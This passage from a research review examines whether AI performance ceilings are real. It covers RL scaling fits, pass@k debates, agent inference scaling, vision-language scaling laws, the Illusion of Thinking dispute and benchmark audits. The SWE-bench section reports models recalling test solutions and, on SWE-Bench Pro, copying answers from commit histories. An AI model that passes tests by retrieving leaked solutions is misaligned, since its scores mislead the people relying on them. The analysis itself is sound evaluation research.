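The method also leaves out the beginning of each run, where the pass rate rises quickly before settling into a different pattern. This hardly matters for the 100,000-hour run, where the ceiling stays at 0.645 when the early data are included. In less stable recipes, the pass rate sometimes flattens prematurely during this early stretch, so choosing the cut-off after looking at the data could change the estimated ceiling. The method also assumes that training remains stable. A copy of the recipe published by the AI company DeepSeek became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, which a sigmoid that only rises cannot represent. Khatri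 and colleagues recommend watching the share of answers cut off by the length limit, which tended to increase before a run went wrong.

All the ceilings in the table also come from training repeatedly on one collection of mathematics problems. The experiments don't show how much a larger or harder collection would raise them. Joint training on mathematics and code gave similarly predictable curves for both subjects, with a mathematics ceiling of 0.595, but these curves still measure performance on problems like those in training.

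Runs with small batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. The held-out pass rate alone would have hidden this plateau, but someone who saw only the plateau might have concluded that training had stopped working altogether.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the equation directly on outside benchmarks. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the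 straight line, while the mixed run bent as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings were much worse than the forecasts. For the mathematics-only model on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the fitted ceiling was 1.0, the highest value allowed, with a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away, although the model actually scored 35%. For the mixed model on the same test, the ceiling was 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps. The run and the scores were identical, so the 10-point difference comes entirely from how they measured compute.

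### Why a sigmoid might appear

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the S-shape. In their simplified model, a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Late in training it already carries out strategies well, and only the choice between them still changes. Let p be the probability of picking a strategy that can work. With one training problem and only a faint penalty for drifting away from the original model, p grows with compute C approximately as

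dp/dC = constant × [p(1 − p)]²

One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the model learns from the contrast between success and failure, which disappears when the model always fails or always succeeds. The other arises because a given change in the model's internal scores moves p most when p is near one half. Growth is therefore slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end.

A sigmoid in log compute only approximates the solution of this equation. Cheng and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square of the range of p that the fit covers, both for the sigmoid and for a straight line in log compute. In one example, where p rises from 0.65 to 0.95, they bound the error at 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line. Since a line with no ceiling can also fit well over a limited range, a good sigmoid fit over such a range is not evidence that a ceiling exists.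 Even in the model, where the true limit is known, the fitted A may differ from it.

### Pretraining also moves the ceiling

ScaleRL used the same pretrained model in most of its runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the pretrained model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because small models can learn it with little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

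Most of the 36 runs ended too early for a sigmoid fit, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines against log compute. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its fitted puzzle score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. Models with lower loss, which predicted human moves better, scored higher, with a rank correlation between −0.93 and −0.99. Models pretrained on more games also tended to improve faster. The slopes are misleading on the easiest puzzles, where the strongest models improved least because they were already close to the maximum score.

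Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models were long enough to estimate ceilings. Across ten runs, the ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of their variance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.73, which suggests that a few widely separated runs account for much of the good fit. The team estimates that finding the ceiling for larger models would take about ten times more reinforcement learning per run.

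Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern outside chess. They took 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and gave each the same further training. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again ended with higher scores. A plateau in reinforcement learning can therefore be a limit of the pretrained model, in which case the way to overcome it is to improve an earlier stage of training.

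### Does the base model set the limit?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at producing answers it could already produce. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that models trained with reinforcement learning have a higher pass@k than their base models when k is small, but that the base models match or beat them when k is large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly sharpens existing patterns of reasoning. If they are right, the base model's pass@k at large k is a kind of ceiling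 for the trained model.

*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with much longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, its team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, using techniques to keep the answers varied and the training stable. *ProRL* reported solution strategies that the base model did not have. Others object to the measure itself. Wen and colleagues showed in 2026 that the comparison can change when evaluators check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

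Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 attempts per problem. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base in percent, before and after training.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | Maths training, pass@1 | Maths and code, pass@1 | Base, pass@1,024 | Maths training, pass@1,024 | Maths and code, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
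| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0 | 24.0 | 31.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| BoxNet (reasoning puzzles) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Training raised pass@1 in every case in this table, but pass@1,024 rose in some cases and fell in others. The AIME results are weak evidence for either side. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the changes after mathematics training amount to two fewer problems solved in one year and two more in the other. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. The BoxNet gain is larger and harder to dismiss. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, showed a similar gain on BoxNet after mathematics training, from 16% to 30%, even though its pass@1 fell.

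Cheng and colleagues argue that neither a rise nor a fall in pass@k at large k shows whether the model has learned anything new, because the metric depends mostly on problems that the model rarely solves. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Raising the rate to 1% makes success nearly certain, and lowering it to 0.01% cuts the chance to 10%. Training can cause either change merely by shifting probability between strategies the model already has.

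They also used a language model to sort answers by solution method, taking 16 from the base model and 16 from the mathematics-trained model on each of 240 questions. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model, which supports Yue and colleagues. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16. These methods may not be new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. On one programming question, 11 of the 16 trained answers used a binary search and none of the base answers did. That is a large shift, but it is consistent with the base model using binary search up to about 17% of the time.

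Chess allows a closer look because Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. A uniform sharpening of all preferences explained only part of the change. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, and additional pretraining often raised it more. These results are also consistent with both readings, since a model already plays a move with a probability just under 5% about once in 20 tries.

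Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a limit. A language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so "beyond the base model" is only clear if the number of attempts is stated. That number also matters during training. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a success 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512, as in *BroRL*, 40% of the time. So the base model restricts what reinforcement learning can easily discover, but less so with more attempts or when practice on easier problems carries over to harder ones.

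Neither position explains why single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) levels off where it does. After training on mathematics and code, the Qwen model solved 11% of the BoxNet puzzles in one attempt, while its base model solved 34% when given 1,024 attempts. Even if Yue and colleagues are right that the base model's coverage is a hard limit, pass@1 could triple before reaching it.

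## Experiments with more compute at inference

A trained model can use more compute at inference by working longer on one attempt, either reasoning further or taking more steps with its tools, or by making several independent attempts at the same problem. Researchers call the first sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. A plateau in one is weak evidence of a plateau in the other, since an agent that gains nothing from a longer run may still solve the problem by starting again.

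More attempts help only if the selection method picks a correct one. Coverage, called pass@k in the previous section, is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. It never falls as the number of attempts grows, and it approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. A user who receives a single answer cares more about selection accuracy, the share of problems for which the chosen answer is correct.

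Selection accuracy can have a much lower ceiling, which depends on the selection method. An agent that picks among its attempts at random scores no better on average than one that makes a single attempt. Accuracy under majority voting approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, voting will settle on the right answer. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more attempts make voting more likely to select that answer.

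### A plateau test for agents

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of scaling for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its test, General AgentBench, combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks in web search, coding, tool use and reasoning over long documents. The agent sees 301 tools at once and must work out which ones each task requires. The researchers tested ten models at ordinary settings and used five of them in the scaling experiments.

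For sequential scaling, the team set a context budget, which limited how much text, including tool results, could accumulate during a run. If the agent tried to finish early, the harness prompted it to keep working, and when the budget ran out, the harness prompted it for a final answer. The agent started from scratch at each budget rather than continuing a shorter run. Scores often rose and then fell. On coding, the open model Qwen3-235B rose from 13.9% at 64,000 tokens to 27.7% at 96,000, then fell to 18.4% at 128,000. On tool use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% at 64,000 tokens to 30.3% at 128,000.

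A fresh run can fail by chance on a task that an earlier run solved, so Li and colleagues defined a plateau statistically. For each step from one budget to the next, they record whether each task went from wrong to right (+1), from right to wrong (−1) or stayed the same (0). They average these changes and compute a lower confidence limit:

lower limit = average gain − 1.645 × standard error

The standard error comes from a paired bootstrap that resamples the tasks 10,000 times, with a small correction because the tasks are drawn from a finite benchmark. The plateau is the budget at the end of the last step whose lower limit is above zero. If no step qualifies, it is the smallest budget.

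The paper works through the definition for Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks.

| Context budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Change from previous budget (points) | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 5.1% | – | – |
| 80,000 | 12.6% | +7.5 | Above zero |
| 96,000 | 14.6% | +2.0 | Above zero |
| 112,000 | 20.1% | +5.5 | Above zero |
| 128,000 | 18.1% | −2.0 | −4.5 points |

The plateau is therefore at 112,000 tokens. However, a lower limit below zero means only that the test has not detected a gain, which is not evidence of no gain (see the section on curve fitting). Here the data do provide some such evidence, because a lower limit of −4.5 points around an estimate of −2.0 implies an upper limit of about +0.5, so a larger gain over the last step is unlikely. But that step increases the budget by only 14%. Half a point per 14% is about 8 points per tenfold increase, far more than the one point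 that McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute treat as weak remaining growth. The result therefore doesn't rule out a substantial gain at a million tokens.

Li and colleagues write that more closely spaced budgets locate the plateau more precisely. With a fixed number of tasks, closer spacing also makes each gain harder to detect. Suppose a model gains 8 points over the whole range, and 12% of 189 tasks change their result between any two fresh runs. The measured gain in a step then has to be about 4 points for its lower limit to exceed zero. A single step of 8 points would almost always pass this test. If the gain is split into four steps of 2 points, each has roughly a one-in-five chance of passing, and if all four fail, the definition puts the plateau at the smallest budget even though performance improves throughout.

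The definition can also place the plateau too high, because it is based on the last significant step rather than the highest score. On the search tasks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.6% at 64,000 tokens, then 12.1%, 5.5%, 12.6% and 12.6% as the budget grew. The rise from 5.5% to 12.6% is significant regardless of which tasks changed, so the formula puts the plateau at 112,000 tokens, and anyone who chose that budget would use more tokens than at 64,000 and get a much lower score.

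The smallest budget may have left the agent too few tokens to work on the task, since the tool descriptions take up almost 64,000 tokens according to one part of the paper and 42,000 according to another. Some of Qwen3-235B's early rise may therefore be due only to the agent having enough tokens left for the task.

The search budgets also span only a factor of two. The UK AI Security Institute tested a far wider range, and scores flattened on HealthBench but rose on Humanity's Last Exam. Its curves show the best score so far within each attempt, so they can never fall, unlike those for General AgentBench, and they are closer to coverage than to selection accuracy. This makes the HealthBench result more convincing, since even the best of a model's submissions hardly improved, but weakens the Humanity's Last Exam result, because a user who receives only the final answer might see a smaller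 gain.

### Whether a different strategy removes the plateau

Prompting an agent to keep working is a crude way to use more compute, so Li and colleagues tried two alternatives on two models, in coding and tool use. In one, the agent summarised its progress before each new turn. In the other, GPT-5, a stronger model, checked the agent's work and gave feedback. The longest budget is 128,000 tokens in one of the paper's tables and 144,000 in another, although the scores are the same.

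| Strategy | Qwen3-235B, coding: best score | At longest budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool use: best score | At longest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to keep working | 27.7% | 18.4% | 48.9% | 30.3% |
| Summaries | 24.1% | 17.8% | 47.7% | 29.1% |
| Feedback from GPT-5 | 28.0% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 38.7% |

Performance declined under all three strategies, but the results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the plateau is an inherent limit of sequential scaling. Feedback reduced Qwen's decline in coding from 9.3 points to 4.9 and Gemini's decline in tool use from 18.6 points to 11.7, so the size of the decline depends on the strategy. The experiments also excluded methods that compress the agent's context, on the grounds that these shrink the context instead of adding compute.

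Forcing agents to continue could explain part of the decline. Li and colleagues observed that agents often failed at longer budgets on tasks they had got right at shorter ones, and repeated prompts to reconsider may lead them to abandon correct answers. A control could treat the budget as a maximum and let agents stop when they consider the task finished. If scores then stayed level at long budgets, the harness would have caused the decline.

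### Correct attempts that the agent doesn't choose

For parallel scaling, the agents made up to four independent attempts at each task. In the most realistic selection method, the agent compared two attempts at a time, kept the better one, and submitted the final winner. The table shows the published scores averaged across the five models.

| Domain | One attempt | Coverage with four attempts | Accuracy of the attempt chosen from four | Share of the coverage gain that the choice captured |
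|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% | 49% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 64% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% | None |

In tool use, three extra attempts raised coverage by 14 points but did not improve accuracy. The agents chose among their attempts no better than a random draw would have. In two further experiments with up to 16 attempts, coverage kept rising, and a gap between coverage and accuracy remained under every selection method. The plateau in the accuracy of selected answers is therefore not a limit on what these models can produce.

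Some of the paper's other comparisons measure something other than how well a model chooses among attempts. Majority voting scored higher than pairwise comparison in most cases, but for coding tasks the vote counts how many attempts passed the hidden tests, which a deployed agent couldn't see. The paper also reports that GPT-5 is generally a worse judge than the models themselves. GPT-5's score depends on how many correct attempts it accepts, and on search tasks it accepted only about a third of them even when there was a single attempt. A system with one attempt would simply submit it, so part of this gap comes from the scoring.

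Selection matters much less where a program can check answers. If a user's own tests or a proof checker can identify a correct attempt, selection accuracy equals coverage, and more attempts keep helping as long as coverage rises. The same model can therefore have a lower ceiling on web research than on formal proofs, mainly because a program can check the proofs and not because the model is better at finding them.

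### Questions that larger models and sharper images don't fix

An average score can hide which problems respond to compute. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked at how vision-language models, which answer questions about images, did on individual questions. They tested 26 open models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, whose language parts ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks with high-resolution images. They resized the images to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer side, which changed the number of visual tokens, the units in which the image reaches the language model. Combining models, benchmarks and image sizes gave 650 conditions.

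To these the team fitted what they call the Separable Law:

error = floor + A / N^α + B / R^β

N is the size of the language model and R is the number of visual tokens. The equation has the same form as the Chinchilla law, with visual tokens in place of training tokens. Separate fits for 20 combinations of model series and benchmark together explain 90% of the variance in error. N reflects more than inference compute, because larger models in a series sometimes had different training data or a different vision component. The curves therefore mix the effects of pretraining and inference.

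The fitted floors provide little evidence of a ceiling. In 12 of the 20 fits, the floor is 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed. This means that a higher floor did not improve the fit, not that an error floor of 0.1% was measured. The other eight estimates range from 0.01 to 0.50, but for seven of them the 95% interval extends down to 0.001. The exception is InternVL3.5 on MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of real-world scenes, where the floor is 0.46 and the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.48. When the team lowered the largest exponent allowed from 10 to 3, that estimate fell to 0.38, well below the original interval, though the fit also became worse. The interval accounts for the choice of images but not for the limits set on the search.

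A floor near zero can also be misleading. On the same benchmark, the fit for the older InternVL2.5 has the minimum floor and a size exponent of 0.058. With that exponent, halving the part of the error that depends on model size would take a model about 150,000 times larger. The equation has practically no floor, but that part of the error would hardly fall for any realistic model.

Token count is also a poor choice of horizontal axis for InternVL. These models cut an image into tiles according to its shape, so enlarging the image barely changes the number of tokens. Within a typical group, the largest token count was only 1.22 times the smallest, and β reached its upper limit of 10 in nine of the twelve InternVL fits. On one benchmark, replacing the token count with a measure of the image detail that reaches the model raised the share of variance explained from 52–59% to 94–96%.

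The question-level analysis covers 19,890 trajectories, each of which follows one question through all the conditions of one model series. In 30.7% of them, average accuracy was below 20%. Zhao and colleagues call these questions "ceiling bound" and say that a substantial fraction of questions never responds to scaling.

This grouping is partly circular because it uses the same results it is meant to explain. If every model in a series answered a question correctly at the largest of six image sizes and wrongly at the other five, the average would be 17%, and the question would count as ceiling bound even though the largest images raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Some questions in the group also responded to more compute. Between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, the probability the models gave the correct option rose by more than 5 points in 32% of these trajectories and fell by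 more than 5 points in 28%.

Further checks address some of this criticism. The team assigned questions to groups using half of the conditions and measured accuracy on the other half. The ceiling-bound questions still scored 7% to 9% and improved by at most 1.2 points per doubling of N × R. In a subset with enough data, 85% of the ceiling-bound trajectories stayed below 20% accuracy in the highest quarter of compute, so cases like the invented one are uncommon. A stricter rule, which requires low performance at high compute and little change on several measures, selects 8% to 16% of trajectories, a better estimate of the unresponsive share than 30.7%. However, both halves of the data cover the same range of compute, so the checks don't show what would happen beyond it.

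Predictions were less accurate beyond the fitted range. The law's typical error was 4.5 points when the team left out a model size from the middle of the range, and 7.4 points when they left out the smallest or largest size. A floor is a prediction for unlimited model size and unlimited visual tokens, which is much further from the data than either test.

None of these checks rules out faulty answer keys. In the highest quarter of compute, the ceiling-bound trajectories averaged 8.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing on a four-option question, so the models must often be choosing a particular wrong option. Either a tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key would have this effect, and a wrong key would look equally persistent in both halves of the data. About 18% of the questions common to all five model series were ceiling bound in every series, and human experts could start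 by checking the answer keys for those.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers can make a task harder and see where performance fails, rather than measure how far more compute raises a score on a fixed task. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. They tested reasoning models from early 2025, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could use up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

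Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The number of reasoning tokens at first grew with the size of the puzzle, but it began to shrink near the size where accuracy reached zero, even though the models were still well below the token limit. Given an equal total token budget, versions of the models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles and worse on medium ones, and they also failed on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached a fundamental limit in how their reasoning scales with difficulty.

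*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a short reply that, according to its human author, was written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. It attributed the collapse to the test, arguing that the models had some awareness of their output limits, that the automatic grading failed to measure what they could do, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. The puzzles are described in enough detail to check parts of this argument by calculation.

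In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, and the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. If writing a move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need around 41,000 tokens and 13 disks around 82,000. Failure at 13 or more disks would therefore be an artefact of the token limit. A model that lists the moves in both its reasoning and its answer would run out of tokens at 12 disks, but the limit can't explain failures on much smaller stacks.

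Small error rates also compound over long solutions. A model that makes each move correctly with 99.9% probability, and never notices a mistake, would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. A chart of these results would look like a sudden collapse in reasoning, even though each move is equally reliable.

The objection about impossible puzzles concerns River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. For more than three pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people. A short argument shows that six or more pairs can never cross in such a boat:

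- As long as there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent. The people on each bank therefore form complete pairs.
- In this situation, a boat for three can carry only one pair at a time without breaking up the others, unless it takes all the agents from one bank at once. One pair crosses and one pair has to bring the boat back, so nothing is gained.
- The first crossing that splits up the agents takes at most three of them, which leaves at least n − 3. The returning pair raises this to n − 2. To get any further, all the remaining agents must fit in the boat, so n − 2 can be at most 3.

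Five pairs is therefore the maximum. A score of zero on larger versions reflects an impossible task and says nothing about the model.

Neither objection explains failures in Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. The shortest solution for 20 checkers takes 120 moves, which fits easily within the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the models struggle to carry out a long procedure as well as to find one.

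The two sides partly disagree about what the test should measure. The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves, to separate understanding an algorithm from executing it. Requiring every move is a fault in a test of whether a model knows the algorithm, but it is essential to testing whether the model can execute thousands of steps without an error, and by that measure the collapse is a real limit of that model.

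The sample was also small, at 25 attempts per model and puzzle size. Zero successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. At that rate, repeated attempts could reach high coverage, with a simulator to recognise valid solutions. A better experiment would use at most five pairs in River Crossing, keep the Tower of Hanoi well below the token limit, and report the error rate per move alongside the share of puzzles solved.

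### How the harness moves a ceiling

ARC-AGI-3 is a test that uses interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed to control what a model keeps in view during a long task.

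The two scores show that 62.7% was not a limit of the task or of the trained model. They are not points on a scaling curve, and they don't show whether more tokens would have raised either one. The foundation treats the Standard score as the one for comparing models from different companies, since those models run under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant to what the model can achieve with suitable software. Comparing the harnesses at equal compute would show how much of the gap comes from better use of tokens and how much from using more of them.

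The result also calls for caution about the plateau in General AgentBench. Context management resembles the methods that Li and colleagues excluded from their experiments. It might not help their agents as much, but a plateau measured without it doesn't establish a general limit on long runs.

The list of available tools can change a model's score considerably. GPT-5 averaged 60.9% across the seven parts of General AgentBench when given only the tools intended for each benchmark, and 47.1% when given all 301 tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.3% to 24.0% on the reasoning tasks, which require no tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16.2% to 23.1% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. Li and colleagues attribute such search gains to tools from other benchmarks that happened to be useful.

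The length of the tool list may not be the main reason for the losses. Cutting it from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool-use score only from 34.8% to 35.5%. In one of the two tool-use benchmarks, about 40% of the model's calls went to tools meant for other tasks, so confusion between tools probably contributed more there.

A researcher who finds a plateau at inference can test for these effects by rerunning the model at every compute budget with a second harness. If the curves level off at different heights, at least the lower plateau is not a limit of the model. If they level off at the same height, the harness is less likely to be the cause, although two harnesses with the same token limit or method of choosing answers could produce the same plateau.

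## Audits of benchmarks and metrics

Running a model under a second harness can expose a fault in the surrounding software, but both runs still use the same questions, answer key and scoring rule. To find faults there, someone has to audit the test item by item. Suppose a share f of the items is faulty, and a model passes a share q of the sound items and a share g of the faulty ones:

score = (1 − f) × q + f × g

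A perfect model has q = 1, so the ceiling of the test is 1 − f + f × g. If the answer key is wrong, g is close to zero for a strong model, because the model's correct answer disagrees with the key. If the grader accepts only some correct solutions, g is between zero and one.

Faulty questions also hide progress when scores are near the maximum. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty, and a model fails 40 of the faulty questions and 10 sound ones. It scores 95.0%. A successor that fails 40 faulty questions but only 5 sound ones scores 95.5%. It has halved its real mistakes, but the difference in scores is smaller than the standard error of either score.

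Scores on a test with no faulty items can still level off if it has too few hard ones, because every strong model then passes nearly everything. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that leading models scored within a 30-point range on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro but across a 70-point range on a harder one, DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, so a test that separates the strongest models may be useless for tracking weaker ones.

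### Relabelling fifteen benchmarks

Researchers often assume that once models reach 90% to 95% on a test, the remaining errors come from faults in the test. Vendrow et al. (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using fifteen older benchmarks in mathematics, logic, reading, common sense, and understanding tables and images. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be attainable.

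For most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark. One arithmetic problem, for example, put cows in ten stalls and then divided new cows among "the twenty stalls". Bad questions were far more common than bad answer keys. In the fourteen text benchmarks, the team removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answers to only 26. One reading test lost 86 of its 250 questions.

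The remaining errors were real model failures, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model scored 100%. Most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. These failures had been hard to notice among the faulty questions, and developers had little reason to look for them after deciding a test was finished.

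Models can score above the ceiling implied by a benchmark's share of faulty questions, because they can often guess what the writer of an ambiguous question meant. In SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, 30 of the 300 sampled questions were faulty, which suggests a ceiling of 90%. But Vendrow and colleagues note that the reported errors for leading models were fewer than the test's faults, so the models must have matched the answer key on some faulty questions.

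The inspection method also misses faults where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because nobody inspects those questions. The counts are therefore lower bounds, and they mostly cover faults that reduce scores rather than raise them.

### Scores above the implied ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also focused on failures, covering only the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

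Each task takes a real problem report from one of twelve open-source Python projects and asks a model to fix the code. The model does not see the tests that decide whether it succeeded. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI found the following faults:

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
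| Tests check functions that the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

One task's tests are too narrow because they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. Another task's tests are too broad because the original code change fixed three problems, but the description given to the model covers only one. A model that fixes the described problem can still fail because of the other two.

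The earlier ceiling estimate of about 84% (418 of 500 tasks) assumes that nobody can pass the 82 faulty tasks and that the other 418 are sound. The second assumption is fairly safe for this calculation because o3 consistently passed the 362 tasks outside the audit, which means each has at least one acceptable solution.

The first assumption has clearly failed. As of September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on *SWE-bench Verified*, or 485 of 500 tasks. Even if all 15 of its failures were on faulty tasks, it passed 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI scored above 96%, so each passed at least 63 of them.

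One explanation is *contamination*, meaning that a model was trained on the test problems or their solutions. The projects are public, and AI developers commonly train on public code. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

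The company then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to elicit details they should not have known. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

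The other explanation is that the faulty tasks were always solvable. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible". A model might guess a function name from the project's naming conventions, or notice and fix the two related problems as well. If the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82, and other models can pass them honestly, the ceiling rises to 89.8%. That is still below the latest scores, though stronger models might guess correctly more often.

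Answers can also leak through the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). This problem is separate from the broken tasks reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

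Researchers could distinguish recall from good guessing by writing new tasks that are as underspecified as the old faulty ones, using code published after a model's training ended. A model that guesses well should do about equally well on both sets, whereas one that relies on recall should do much worse on the new tasks.

The score is hard to interpret. Someone who treated 83.6% as a firm limit in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, would have predicted a rise of at most three points. The best score has since risen by 16 points, but some of that increase may come from exposure and some from better harnesses. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that upgrading its software and token limits significantly improved performance.

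### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems written and checked by experts. A specialist typically needs hours to solve one, and days for the hardest. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June after a human review. The changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is detailed enough to work out how many problems had errors.

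| Part of the test | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed | Problems now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |

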